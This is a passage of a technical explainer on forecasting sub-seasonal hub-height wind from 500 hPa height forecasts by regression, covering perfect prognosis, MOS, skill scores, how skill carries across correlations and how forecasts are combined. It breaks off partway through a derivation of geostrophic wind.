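# Forecasting a hard-to-predict weather variable from an easier one: when regression can transfer skill

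## The problem and the tools: fields, ensembles, regression and skill scores

Weather forecasts lose accuracy with lead time, the interval between the issue of a forecast and the moment it is for. The loss is faster for some variables than others. Broad patterns of pressure several kilometres above the ground, for example, stay partly predictable for longer than the wind at one place. Since the late 1950s forecasters have exploited relationships between such variables with regression, a statistical method that estimates one variable (the predictand) from one or more others (the predictors). A weather model forecasts the large-scale pattern, and a regression equation fitted to past data turns that pattern into an estimate of the local variable. Forecasters use this estimate on its own or combine it with the direct forecast, which is the weather model's own forecast of the local variable.

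### A wind farm and next month's wind

A wind farm operator has to stop some turbines for a week of maintenance next month. Stopping them loses much less output in a calm week than in a windy one, so the operator wants to know each week's average wind near hub height. *Seasonal predictions of energy-relevant climate variables through Euro-Atlantic Teleconnections* (Cionni, 2022) reports that, until a few years ago, the energy sector used weather forecasts out to 15 days and climatology beyond that. Climatology is the long-term distribution of a variable for the time of year. It costs almost nothing to produce, so a forecast is useful to the operator only if it beats climatology.

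The direct wind forecast has skill for two or three weeks. *Verification of European Subseasonal Wind Speed Forecasts* (Lynch, Brayshaw and Charlton-Perez, 2014) examined the monthly forecasts of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) for the winters of 2008 to 2012. Over the United Kingdom, forecasts of the average wind for days 14 to 20 correlated with outcomes at about 0.6. At a lead time of 22 days, little or no correlation remained. The 0.6 is probably too high, since forecasts for 20 past winters gave a lower, though still significant, correlation. For wind 100 metres above the ground (U100), *How Skillful Are the European Subseasonal Predictions of Wind Speed* (2022) reports skill beyond two weeks and, for certain regions and measures, up to six weeks.

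Meanwhile the forecast of the large-scale flow still has some skill. This flow is usually measured by Z500, the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hPa. In *The Forecast Skill Horizon*, Buizza and Leutbecher (2015) looked for the lead time at which ECMWF's forecasts from 2012 and 2013 stopped being significantly better than climatology. In the northern hemisphere outside the tropics, they found limits of 21 to 22 days for Z500 and 17 days for the west-east wind at 850 hPa, roughly 1.5 km up. For eight-day averages, the limits rose to 26 and 23 days. Forecasts of height therefore kept their skill only three to five days longer than forecasts of wind.

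Tian, Le Coz and colleagues (2024), in *Improving sub-seasonal wind-speed forecasts in Europe with a non-linear model*, compared the skill of Z500 forecasts with that of U100 itself, using weekly winter averages. Z500 had the higher skill in every week up to the sixth. They averaged Z500 over the Atlantic and Europe but U100 over Europe alone, so part of the gap may come from the difference in region. Newer systems have skill at longer lead times for both height and wind. Rauba, Cikojević and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables*, tested a machine-learning model on nearly five years of forecasts. For wind 10 metres above the ground, it had skill up to 30 to 40 days ahead for daily means and 50 to 60 days ahead for weekly means. For Z500, it still had skill at the end of the plotted range. They call these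 numbers indicative, and the skill left at such lead times is small.

### The height field, ensembles and records of the past

Pressure falls with altitude, reaching 500 hPa at about 5.5 km, higher over warm air than over cold. A map of this height, Z500, resembles a relief map, with ridges and troughs hundreds or thousands of kilometres across. ("Geopotential" refers to a small correction for variations in gravity.) Outside the tropics, the wind at that level blows nearly along the contours, and faster where the contours are closer together, because the pressure force and the effect of the Earth's rotation nearly balance. The map therefore gives a fairly good estimate of the wind at 5.5 km. The wind at a turbine hub follows the same pattern more loosely because hills, coasts and friction with the ground alter it.

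A single run of a weather model gives one forecast but no estimate of its uncertainty. Forecasting centres therefore run an ensemble of many forecasts, called members, which start from slightly different states and often include random changes to how the model treats physical processes. The mean of the members serves as a best estimate and their spread as an estimate of the uncertainty. The ECMWF forecasts that Tian and colleagues describe have 50 perturbed members and one unperturbed run.

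Fitting and testing a regression both require a record of past weather. A reanalysis supplies one by combining historical observations with a weather model to reconstruct the state of the atmosphere on a regular grid. The usual choice is ERA5, from ECMWF. Researchers treat the reanalysis as the truth, but its accuracy depends on location and scale. Lynch and colleagues compared an earlier ECMWF reanalysis with measurements from masts and found small errors at sea. On land, the random error shrank only when they averaged many stations across 300 to 400 km. A good score against a reanalysis is therefore stronger evidence that a forecast works for a region's wind than for the wind at a single farm.

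One also needs a record of past forecasts. Archived live forecasts are a poor source because centres revise their models every year or so, which leaves a mix of versions in the archive. Centres therefore produce hindcasts by running a current model from past dates. Before each Thursday forecast in the period that Lynch and colleagues studied, ECMWF ran five members from the same calendar day in each of the previous 20 years. Those 100 runs show how the model drifts towards its own climate as the lead time grows, and forecasters subtract this drift from the live forecast. Hindcasts cover many more winters than live forecasts, but they usually have fewer members, which somewhat lowers their measured skill.

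### Downscaling and correction

Regression has two uses that are easy to confuse, downscaling and correction. Downscaling adds local detail to a coarse field, for example by estimating the wind at a place from a map of Z500, whether or not the weather model forecasts that wind itself. Correction adjusts an existing forecast. The simplest correction is to subtract the average error, so if temperature forecasts have been 2 degrees too warm on average, one subtracts 2 degrees. When Buizza and Leutbecher removed the average error from ECMWF's Z500 forecasts, the limit of skill in the northern hemisphere increased from 19 days to 22.

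The same regression equation can be used for both downscaling and correction. In *Improving the skill of sub-seasonal forecasts of wind speed and surface temperature*, Goutham, Plougonven and colleagues (2022) used large-scale fields to compute 50 new members for the surface variables. These members alone form a regressed forecast, which is plain downscaling. The team then pooled them with the 50 members of the direct forecast to make a 100-member hybrid forecast, in which the regression corrects the direct forecast. *Statistical Downscaling to Improve the Subseasonal Predictions of Energy-Relevant Surface Variables* (2023) takes the same two steps for U100 and for temperature across Europe.

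### Perfect prognosis and model output statistics

In perfect prognosis one fits the regression to observed values of both variables, or to a reanalysis, and afterwards feeds it the forecast predictor as if that forecast were perfect. The name, as the American Meteorological Society's *Perfect prognostic* entry explains, comes from this assumption. The linear version that Tian and colleagues use is

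$$\hat{y}_g = \beta_{0,g} + \sum_{i=1}^{G} \beta_{i,g}\, x_i ,$$

where $\hat{y}_g$ is the estimated U100 at grid point $g$, $x_i$ is Z500 at grid point $i$, and the $\beta$ are coefficients that the fit determines. Their Z500 map has 22 by 59 points, so each wind estimate rests on 1,298 predictors and an intercept, and they fit a separate equation for each of 266 points in Europe. The attraction of the method is the supply of data, since reanalyses reach back decades and do not depend on any one forecast model. Its weakness lies in the assumption. An equation fitted to true heights contains no allowance for the errors of a height forecast three weeks old.

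Model output statistics (MOS) replaces the observed predictors with forecast ones. One collects past forecasts at a given lead time, pairs them with what then happened, and fits the regression to the pairs, so that the coefficients absorb the typical errors of the forecasts. Siegert and Stephenson (2019), in *Forecast Recalibration and Multimodel Combination*, work through an example with December sea temperatures in the tropical Pacific, forecast five months ahead. Their fitted equation is

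$$\hat{y} = -15.70 + 1.57\,x ,$$

so a forecast of 27.0 °C becomes 26.69 °C. Here predictor and predictand are the same variable, but they note that other variables, or the same variable elsewhere, can enter the equation as well; a Z500 forecast can thus serve as a MOS predictor for wind. The price is a need for hindcasts at every lead time, and for a new fit when the forecast model changes. Vannitsem, Bremnes and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts*, trace perfect prognosis to work by Klein and colleagues in 1959 and MOS to Glahn and Lowry in 1972. The two methods generally give different slopes for the same pair of variables, more so as forecasts get worse.

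### Scores

The simplest measure of a forecast is the correlation between forecasts $f_t$ and observations $o_t$ over many dates $t$, where bars denote averages over the dates:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (f_t-\bar f)(o_t-\bar o)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (f_t-\bar f)^2 \,\sum_t (o_t-\bar o)^2}} .$$

Researchers usually compute correlation from anomalies, which are departures from the normal value for the date. Otherwise a forecast could score well just by reproducing the seasonal cycle, such as January being windier than July. Correlation is unaffected by constant errors and errors of scale, so a forecast that is always 3 m/s too high can still have a correlation of 1. Lynch and colleagues therefore treat correlation as the skill a forecast could show after good calibration, which adjusts its mean, spread or probabilities to match observations.

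The mean squared error (MSE) does count such errors. It is the average of $(f_t-o_t)^2$, with the ensemble mean as the forecast, and the mean squared error skill score sets it against the error of climatology:

$$\mathrm{MSSS} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{forecast}}}{\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{climatology}}} .$$

A perfect forecast scores 1, a forecast no better than climatology scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Rescaling the forecast with the best-fitting straight line makes its score against the average observation equal to $r^2$ in the data used for the fit. The correlation of 0.6 for British winds would then correspond to a skill score of 0.36.

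Neither measure takes account of the spread of an ensemble. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does. It is the squared distance between the forecast's cumulative distribution and the observation's, which jumps from 0 to 1 at the observed value, summed over all possible values. For an ensemble of $M$ members $x_1,\dots,x_M$ and an observation $y$ it reduces to

$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} |x_m - y| \;-\; \frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{M} |x_m - x_n| .$$

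The first term is the average distance of the members from the observation. The second gives back part of the distance that is due to spread. Lower is better, and for a single forecast the CRPS is just the absolute error. Suppose that the wind next month turns out to be 8 m/s, and compare three invented ensembles that all have a mean of 7 m/s:

| Ensemble | Members (m/s) | Distance from observation | Spread term | CRPS (m/s) |
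|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate spread | 5, 7, 9 | 1.67 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| No spread | 7, 7, 7 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Climatology | 3, 7, 11 | 3.00 | 1.78 | 1.22 |

The squared error of the mean is 1 in every row, but the CRPS differs. The skill score relative to climatology, $1-\mathrm{CRPS}/\mathrm{CRPS}_{\text{climatology}}$, is 0.36 for the ensemble with moderate spread and 0.18 for the one with no spread. A method can therefore improve the CRPS by giving the ensemble a more suitable spread, even if the ensemble mean predicts the wind no more accurately.

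Skill scores from different studies are seldom interchangeable, for two reasons. The CRPS tends to improve as an ensemble grows, so Tian and colleagues reduced their 200-member ensembles to ten representative values before comparing them with ECMWF's ten members. Skill also depends on the climatology used as the reference. Tian and colleagues use a rolling 15-year climatology, whereas Rauba and colleagues draw 200 members from the preceding 50 years, with more weight on recent years, and warn that their limits of skill are sensitive to that choice.

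The spread-skill ratio checks whether the spread is right:

$$\mathrm{SSR} = \frac{\sqrt{\text{average variance of the members}}}{\sqrt{\text{MSE of the ensemble mean}}} .$$

An ensemble with a typical spread of 1.5 m/s and a typical error of 2 m/s has a spread-to-error ratio of 0.75. The ratio should be near 1, so this ensemble is overconfident. Regressed forecasts tend to have ratios below 1 because, as *Quantile Regression, Variational Autoencoders, and Diffusion Models for Uncertainty Quantification* (Tian, Charantonis and colleagues, 2025) explains, ordinary regression returns only the average wind for a given Z500 map and leaves out the variation around that average.

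### What the operator needs to know

In *Improving dynamical sub-seasonal forecasts with machine learning and ensemble barycenters*, Charantonis, Flamary and colleagues justify regression on the condition that the surface field depends strongly on another field, which the weather model forecasts better. The wind farm operator therefore needs to know three things: how well the model forecasts Z500 at the lead time in question, how strongly the wind at hub height depends on Z500, and how good the direct wind forecast already is. The operator can measure the second from a reanalysis, without any forecast. The third matters because the weather model computes its wind together with its large-scale flow, so the direct forecast may already include much of what Z500 could contribute.

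## Theory: how much skill a regression can carry across

The wind farm operator can express the three quantities they need as correlations. Let $r$ be the correlation between forecast and true Z500, $\rho$ the correlation between true Z500 and true U100, and $d$ the correlation between the direct U100 forecast and true U100. Under one further condition, a U100 forecast computed from the Z500 forecast has a correlation of $\rho r$ with true U100, which the operator can compare with $d$.

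### The product rule

To begin with, let a single number describe the large-scale flow, for example the difference in Z500 between two places. Write $X$ for its true value, $F$ for its forecast and $Y$ for the wind. Subtracting the mean from each and dividing by the standard deviation gives all three a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The correlation between any two of them is then simply the average of their product. Linear regression splits the wind into a part that follows the flow and a residual $e$:

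$$Y = \rho X + e .$$

The residual is uncorrelated with $X$ and has variance $1-\rho^2$. Multiplying both sides by $F$ and averaging over many dates gives

$$\mathrm{corr}(F,Y) = \rho\, r + \overline{F e} .$$

If the forecast is uncorrelated with the residual, the last term is zero and only the product $\rho r$ remains. The further condition is therefore that the flow forecast adds no information about the wind once the true flow is known, which statisticians call conditional independence. The product rule needs only the weaker, linear form of this condition, but the two forms are equivalent for normally distributed variables, as *A review of Gaussian Markov models for conditional independence* (2016) sets out. The regression multiplies $F$ by a constant and adds another, which leaves the correlation unchanged, so the regressed forecast also has a correlation of $\rho r$ with the wind.

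The rule is a special case of a standard formula for partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains between two variables after regression on a third. Glowienka-Hense, Hense and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing forecast systems with multiple correlation decomposition based on partial correlation*, use it to compare forecast systems. In the present notation it reads

$$\mathrm{corr}(F,Y \mid X) = \frac{\mathrm{corr}(F,Y)-\rho\, r}{\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)(1-r^2)}} ,$$

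and it is zero exactly when the product rule holds. One can test a partial correlation in the same way as an ordinary one, with slightly fewer degrees of freedom, so anyone with a set of hindcasts can check the condition.

Take $\rho = 0.66$, a plausible value for wind and height, and $r = 0.5$. The regressed forecast then correlates 0.33 with the wind. In terms of variance, the forecast explains 25% of the variations in the flow and the flow explains 44% of the variations in the wind, but the forecast explains only 11% of the variations in the wind. Mason (2012), in *Do statistical models trade resolution for reliability*, gives a formula that turns such correlations into something an operator can use. If forecast and outcome are jointly normal, the forecast is on the correct side of the average with probability

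$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac{1}{\pi}\arcsin(\text{correlation}) .$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the forecast puts the flow on the correct side of normal in 67% of weeks. The wind forecast, with a correlation of 0.33, is on the correct side in 61% of weeks, compared with 50% for guessing.

The regressed forecast beats the direct forecast when $\rho r > d$, or equivalently when $r > d/\rho$. The table shows how good the Z500 forecast has to be.

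| Direct wind forecast, $d$ | $r$ needed if $\rho=0.5$ | $r$ needed if $\rho=0.66$ | $r$ needed if $\rho=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | impossible | 0.91 | 0.75 |

With $\rho = 0.66$, the height forecast must therefore have a correlation about one and a half times that of the direct wind forecast for the regression to do better. Even a perfect height forecast gives a wind forecast with a correlation of only $\rho$, so the regression cannot beat a direct forecast whose correlation is higher than $\rho$. The last row corresponds to the correlation of about 0.6 that Lynch and colleagues found for British winds in days 14 to 20. At that lead time, a height forecast would need a correlation of 0.91 to do better, which is hard to imagine. The regression has better prospects at longer lead times, when $d$ has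 fallen close to zero but $r$ has not.

Real regressions use a whole map of heights, and some are nonlinear. The rule still holds in both cases with more general definitions of $r$ and $\rho$. Let $g(X)$, which can be any function, be the average wind for a given true map $X$. Then $\rho$ is the correlation between $g(X)$ and the wind, and $r$ is the correlation between the regressed forecast and $g(X)$. Under conditional independence, the skill of the regressed forecast is again $r\rho$. Here $r$ measures skill for the particular combination of heights that matters for the wind at one place. It may be higher or lower than the average skill of Z500 over the Atlantic and Europe, which forecast studies usually report.

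### Two strong links do not guarantee a third

Without the condition on the residual, $\rho$ and $r$ leave the skill of the regressed forecast wide open. The essay *When is correlation transitive* proves that it can lie anywhere in the range

$$\rho\, r \;\pm\; \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)(1-r^2)} .$$

With correlations of 0.66 and 0.5, the range runs from −0.32 to 0.98. The proof splits both the forecast and the wind into a part that follows the true flow, which is $rX$ for the forecast, and a remainder that does not. The product of the two parts that follow the flow contributes $\rho r$ to the correlation. The product of the two remainders contributes the rest, and $\rho$ and $r$ do not limit how the remainders are related. The remainders are perfectly positively correlated at the upper end of the range and perfectly negatively correlated at the lower end.

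A positive result is certain only if $\rho^2 + r^2 > 1$. With $\rho = 0.66$, this requires an $r$ above 0.75. Safer and Watson (2008), in *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies*, calculate how strong two correlations must be to guarantee any chosen level of the third. Positive correlation can also fail to carry across in ordinary data. In an example from Good Morning America, triples correlated positively with base hits among New York Yankees batters, and base hits with home runs, but triples and home runs were not positively correlated.

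For weather forecasts the extremes are implausible. If the height forecast has a correlation of 0.1 with the wind residual, the skill of the regressed forecast rises from 0.33 to about 0.41, and with −0.1 it falls to about 0.25. Such shifts could reverse a close comparison with the direct forecast, but they do not change the general conclusion. The essay also shows that if the variables are drawn at random with the two correlations fixed, the average result is the product $\rho r$. The product is therefore a sensible guess for someone who knows only those two correlations. Forecasters know more than that, and a model of what causes the correlations should improve on the guess, as noted in an exchange below the essay.

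The physical causes make the product rule plausible here but don't guarantee it. A height forecast starts from today's atmosphere and ocean, which affect next month's wind mainly by shaping the flow but may also affect it in other ways. A warm sea surface, for instance, makes the air above it less stable and can strengthen the wind at hub height even if the Z500 map is unchanged. If the weather model's height forecast also responds to sea temperature, it will correlate with the residual. This can also happen when the regression uses a single pressure pattern, because the residual then includes the influence of all other patterns, and the forecast of the first pattern may correlate with some of them. The condition is therefore easier to defend for a regression on the full map than for one on a single index.

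### Why the training data change the slope

Perfect prognosis and MOS produce forecast anomalies of different sizes, which affects the squared error but not the correlation. The perfect-prognosis slope, fitted to true heights, is $\rho$:

$$\hat Y_{\text{PP}} = \rho F, \qquad \mathrm{MSE}_{\text{PP}} = 1 + \rho^2(1-2r) .$$

The climatological average has an error of 1 on this scale. With $r = 0.5$ the bracket is zero, so the regressed forecast has the same squared error as climatology, however strong the link between height and wind. With $r = 0.25$ and $\rho = 0.66$, the error rises to 1.22. These formulas assume an undamped forecast, one whose height anomalies are as large as the true ones. A single run of a weather model is usually close to this, because the model keeps producing realistic ridges and troughs long after it can no longer predict their positions.

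The MOS slope is the correlation between the wind and past forecasts of height:

$$\hat Y_{\text{MOS}} = \rho\, r F, \qquad \mathrm{MSE}_{\text{MOS}} = 1 - \rho^2 r^2 .$$

For the same example, the error is 0.89, or 11% below climatology. Suppose weekly wind averages 8 m/s with a standard deviation of 2 m/s, and the model forecasts a flow anomaly of two standard deviations towards stronger winds. Perfect prognosis then predicts a wind of 10.6 m/s, and MOS predicts 9.3 m/s. Both methods rank the weeks identically and have a correlation of 0.33. MOS has the smaller error because its slope allows for the fact that a forecast anomaly of two standard deviations is followed, on average, by a true anomaly of only one.

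An ensemble can supply this damping without MOS. In a reliable ensemble, the true state behaves statistically like one more member. The members share the predictable part of the anomaly and differ randomly in the rest, so averaging many of them removes the scatter and shrinks the anomalies by the right amount. If the mean of a very large reliable ensemble correlates 0.5 with the true height, its variance is 0.25 instead of 1. The perfect-prognosis slope then gives an error of $1-\rho^2 r^2 = 0.89$, the same as MOS. With 50 members the error is about 0.90, and with ten it is about 0.92. Each member alone correlates only 0.25 with the truth in such an ensemble. Perfect prognosis is therefore defensible when its input is the mean of a good ensemble. If the members resemble one another more than they resemble the truth, which is common, the anomalies of their mean are still too large.

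Marzban, Kalnay and Sandgathe derive the general result in *More on MOS, Perfect Prog, and More*. When both methods use predictors at the same lead time, the error variance of perfect prognosis exceeds that of MOS by the squared difference between the two slopes, which here is $(\rho-\rho r)^2 = 0.11$. Perfect prognosis is also biased whenever the model's average height differs from the true average, whereas the intercept in MOS corrects for that difference.

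A third method, which Marzban, Sandgathe and Kalnay (2006) call RAN in *Utilizing Reanalysis Data in MOS or Perfect Prog*, uses two regressions. The first, fitted to past forecasts and a reanalysis, corrects the height forecast. The second, fitted to the reanalysis heights and the observed wind, converts the corrected height into wind. The combined slope is $r$ times $\rho$. This equals the MOS slope exactly when the product rule holds, and RAN then has the same error as MOS. If the rule fails, RAN has the larger error because it does not use any information the height forecast contains about the wind residual. Its advantage is that the second regression can use about 50 years of reanalysis data. Marzban and colleagues find that MOS has the lower error variance and RAN the lower uncertainty from limited data.

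Perfect prognosis also understates forecast uncertainty. The fit to true heights leaves a residual variance of $1-0.66^2 = 0.56$, so a forecaster who attached this to the undamped forecast would expect errors with a standard deviation of 0.75, when the actual standard deviation is 1.00. In Mason's general analysis of this kind of mistake, a forecaster who overestimates the correlation between predictor and predictand issues probabilities that are too close to 0 or 1. The forecasts become less reliable, meaning that their probabilities no longer match how often events occur. Their resolution, which is how well they separate windy from calm weeks, is unchanged.

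### From a single value to a full distribution

The operator may want the probability that next month's wind will stay below some limit, and for this the forecast has to give a full distribution. One can obtain it by considering every possible flow in turn. Write $p(x\mid F)$ for the probability density of the true flow $x$ given the forecast, and $p(y\mid x)$ for the density of the wind $y$ given the flow. Then

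$$p(y \mid F) = \int p(y \mid x)\, p(x \mid F)\, dx .$$

For example, the forecast might give a 70% chance of a westerly pattern and a 30% chance of a blocked one. If the wind exceeds 8 m/s in 60% of westerly weeks and 20% of blocked weeks, the forecast probability of exceeding 8 m/s is $0.7\times0.6 + 0.3\times0.2 = 0.48$.

The laws of probability alone would give $p(y\mid x,F)$ inside the integral, the density of the wind given both the true flow and its forecast. Replacing it with $p(y\mid x)$ is the conditional independence assumption again, this time in its full form. For normal variables the integral has a simple solution, a normal distribution with mean $\rho r F$ and variance

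$$\underbrace{(1-\rho^2)}_{\text{wind given the flow}} + \underbrace{\rho^2(1-r^2)}_{\text{error of the flow forecast}} = 1-\rho^2 r^2 .$$

The mean is the MOS forecast. In the running example, the first term is 0.56 and the second is 0.33, so nearly two thirds of the remaining uncertainty would persist even if the model forecast the flow perfectly.

In *Probabilistic forecasting of the wind energy resource*, Alonzo, Drobinski and colleagues (2017) apply the mixture formula to daily wind speed in France. They reduce each Z500 map over the North Atlantic and Europe to the strengths of its main patterns. For each location, they combine these strengths, their squares and their products into the single index that best fits the wind. They use daily data from 1979 to 1998 to estimate the distribution of wind speed for each value of the index. To make a forecast, they compute the index from each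 of the 41 members of ECMWF's seasonal ensemble and average the corresponding wind distributions.

This raw version takes the scatter of the members as $p(x\mid F)$, which is correct only if the ensemble is reliable. A second version first recalibrates the ensemble, replacing it with a normal distribution whose mean and variance are fitted to past forecasts. At the seasonal horizon, the raw version gave 90% intervals about as wide as those of climatology. With recalibration, the climatological intervals were about 1.1 times as wide as the forecast's. Narrower intervals are an improvement only if outcomes still fall inside them as often as they should, and in north-eastern France neither version passed a test of this. Still, the comparison illustrates that the formula needs the distribution of the true flow given the forecast, which an ensemble's raw output only approximates.

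### What processing cannot add

A regression takes a forecast as input and computes a new number from it. Information theory sets a limit on what any such computation can achieve. Mutual information, written $I(Y;F)$, measures how much knowledge of $F$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$, and unlike correlation it counts nonlinear relationships. The data processing inequality states that for any function $T$

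$$I\big(Y;T(F)\big) \le I(Y;F) .$$

The inequality also covers functions with a random element, as *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* notes, so adding noise to a forecast cannot increase its information either. Weijs (2014), in *The data processing inequality and environmental model prediction*, applies the result to forecasts of river flow and similar quantities.

According to *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (Catt, 2026), if a forecast is penalized by the negative logarithm of the probability density it gave to the actual outcome, the mutual information is exactly the largest average improvement over climatology that any method can extract from $F$. Catt credits this result to the climate scientist DelSole. The two sides of the inequality are equal only if $T$ preserves everything in $F$ that bears on $Y$. Reducing a map to a few patterns, for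 example, can lose information about $Y$ but cannot add any.

For normal variables, mutual information depends only on the correlation $R$:

$$I = \tfrac12 \ln \frac{1}{1-R^2} .$$

The forecast of the flow has a correlation of 0.5 with the true flow, which corresponds to 0.144 nats of information. The true flow has a correlation of 0.66 with the wind, which corresponds to 0.286 nats. The correlation between the forecast of the flow and the wind is the product, 0.33, which corresponds to 0.058 nats. A well-made wind forecast based on the flow forecast would therefore give the actual outcome a probability density about 6% higher than climatology does, taking the geometric average over many weeks. The 0.058 is smaller than either of the other two values, as it must be. *Predictability and Information Theory. Part II* similarly states that the information a forecast contains about the outcome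 cannot exceed the average predictability of either the real system or the forecast system.

A poor method can turn this information into a forecast that is worse than climatology. Catt splits the average penalty into a part that no method can avoid and a part due to the difference between the issued and the correct distribution. For the undamped perfect-prognosis forecast with its understated variance, the available improvement over climatology is 0.058 nats, but the wrong distribution loses 0.158 nats, which leaves the forecast 0.10 nats worse than climatology. Correcting the slope and the variance recovers the full 0.058 nats without adding any information.

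The inequality applies to ideal functions, but a fitted function may do worse when it uses more of its input. When Alonzo and colleagues raised the number of flow patterns in their index from five to 30, the wind distributions became narrower on average but matched the outcomes less well. The extra patterns contained more information in principle, but the regression also had more coefficients to estimate from the same data.

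The inequality allows a regression on Z500 to have better resolution for the wind at a turbine than the direct wind forecast there, since the Z500 map is not a function of that forecast. It guarantees that neither the wind forecast nor the height forecast holds more information than all of the weather model's outputs together, but it does not determine which of the two holds more. ECMWF's *Separating the signal from the noise* states that post-processing can improve reliability but not resolution. This is right for a procedure that receives a single forecast series and relabels its values. For example, subtracting a bias from the direct wind forecast, or rescaling it, cannot help to tell windy weeks from calm ones. A regression on Z500 uses a different output of the weather model, so this limit does not apply to it.

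This can happen even with a perfect weather model. Suppose that, in an idealized ensemble, the wind is $0.66X$ plus a residual that nobody can predict weeks ahead, and that the model reproduces this relationship exactly. Each member then has its own height and its own random residual, which together determine its wind. The table gives the correlations with the true height or wind when the mean of an unlimited ensemble would have a correlation of 0.5 with the true height.

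| Members | Z500 forecast | Regressed wind forecast | Direct wind forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| 50 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The random residuals of the members add noise to the direct forecast, and averaging reduces it only gradually. The regression avoids this noise because it uses only the heights. Its advantage disappears in a very large ensemble, where the mean wind is already the best estimate that the model's information allows. An improvement measured on hindcasts with about ten members may therefore overstate the gain for a live ensemble of 50 or 100.

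With real models, regression can improve the wind forecast in a second way. A model that smooths out hills and coasts may forecast the flow well but convert it badly into wind near the ground. A regression trained on better wind data replaces the faulty conversion. This advantage does not shrink as the ensemble grows, since every member shares the fault. However, real models also have some skill in forecasting the part of the wind that Z500 does not determine, and the regressed forecast loses this skill.

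### Combining the direct and the regressed forecast

If each forecast contains something that the other lacks, the operator should use both. Let $q$ be the correlation of the regressed forecast with the wind, which is $\rho r$ under the product rule, and let $c$ be the correlation between the regressed and the direct forecast. The best linear combination has a squared correlation with the wind of

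$$R^2 = \frac{d^2+q^2-2\,d\,q\,c}{1-c^2} = d^2 + \frac{(q-d\,c)^2}{1-c^2} .$$

Both forms appear in Glowienka-Hense and colleagues, who call the last term the added value of the second forecast. It is the share of the wind's variance that the regressed forecast explains beyond what the direct forecast already explains. It is zero when

$$q = d\,c .$$

In one example, the direct forecast has $d = 0.30$ and the regressed forecast is slightly worse, with $q = 0.28$. The weights in the table apply to forecasts scaled to a variance of 1.

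| Correlation between the forecasts, $c$ | Weight of direct forecast | Weight of regressed forecast | Correlation of combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.335 |
| 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.307 |
| 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.300 |

The regressed forecast is worse than the direct one in every row, but including it in a hybrid raises the correlation by more than a tenth when $c$ is 0.5. Most of that benefit is gone when $c$ is 0.8. The overlap between the forecasts therefore matters as much as their separate skill, and it is likely to be large here because both come from the same model run. A study that reports only $d$ and $q$ doesn't show whether a hybrid forecast would help.

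Econometricians call the case of zero gain forecast encompassing. One forecast encompasses another if the best combination of the two gives the other no weight. To test for this, one regresses the outcome on both forecasts and checks whether the coefficient of the second differs from zero. The condition $q = dc$ is the product rule with the direct forecast in the middle. It holds when the regressed forecast is related to the wind only through what it shares with the direct forecast. In the idealized ensemble above, the roles are reversed. The direct forecast equals the regressed one plus noise, so the regressed forecast encompasses it, and the operator could ignore the direct forecast.

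Glowienka-Hense and colleagues found a near-complete case of encompassing in temperature forecasts two to five years ahead. They compared two versions of a German climate prediction system that set the ocean's initial state differently. In some regions, including parts of the North Atlantic and the eastern Pacific, the newer version explained more than 20% of the variance beyond what the older one explained. The older version added very little to the newer one, so combining them would hardly have improved on the newer version alone.

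The formula for $R^2$ holds if the forecaster knows the best weights. In practice the forecaster has to estimate them, and with few winters of data the estimates are poor. Siegert and Stephenson show this by extending their tropical Pacific example to six models, with 31 years of data. Ordinary regression gave the models weights between −0.16 and 0.66. On years left out of the fit, its mean squared error was 0.330, compared with 0.281 for equal weights. A compromise that allowed the weights to differ only slightly reached 0.277.

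Equal weights are also what one gets by pooling equal numbers of direct and regressed members, as Goutham and colleagues did. If the two ensemble means have the same variance, their average has a correlation of

$$\frac{d+q}{\sqrt{2(1+c)}}$$

with the wind. For $d = 0.30$ and $q = 0.28$ this is 0.335 when $c$ is 0.5 and 0.306 when $c$ is 0.8, almost identical to the results with ideal weights. The simplicity has a price when the regressed forecast is much the weaker of the two. With $c = 0.5$, ideal weights extract some benefit from any regressed forecast whose correlation exceeds 0.15, but equal weights need more than 0.22. Below that level, pooling makes the ensemble mean worse than the direct forecast alone.

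## Theory: why height stays predictable longer than wind

A regression on Z500 can beat the direct wind forecast only if the weather model forecasts the height field much better than the wind. It often does, partly because wind depends on the slope of the height field. The slope gives extra weight to small features, which forecasts get wrong first. Forecasters can remove much of this disadvantage from the wind forecast without using height.

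### Wind as the slope of the height field

The wind aloft is close to the geostrophic wind, at which the pressure force and the effect of the Earth's rotation would balance exactly. If $Z$ is the height of a pressure surface, with $x$ pointing east and $y$ north, the eastward and northward components of this wind are

$$u = -\frac{g}{f}\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial y}, \qquad v = \frac{g}{f}\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial x} .$$

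Here $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, and $f$ depends on the Earth's rotation rate and the latitude. At 50° north, a height difference of 100 m over 1,000 km corresponds to a wind of about 9 m/s. The relation breaks down near the equator, where $f$ approaches zero, and near the ground, where friction slows the air and turns it towards low pressure.

To see what the slope does to features of different sizes, take a wave in the height field with amplitude $A$ and $k$ full cycles around a latitude circle of length $L$. The number $k$ is the wavenumber. Differentiating $Z = A\sin(2\pi k x/L)$ gives

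$$v = \frac{g}{f}\,\frac{2\pi k}{L}\,A\cos(2\pi k x/L) .$$

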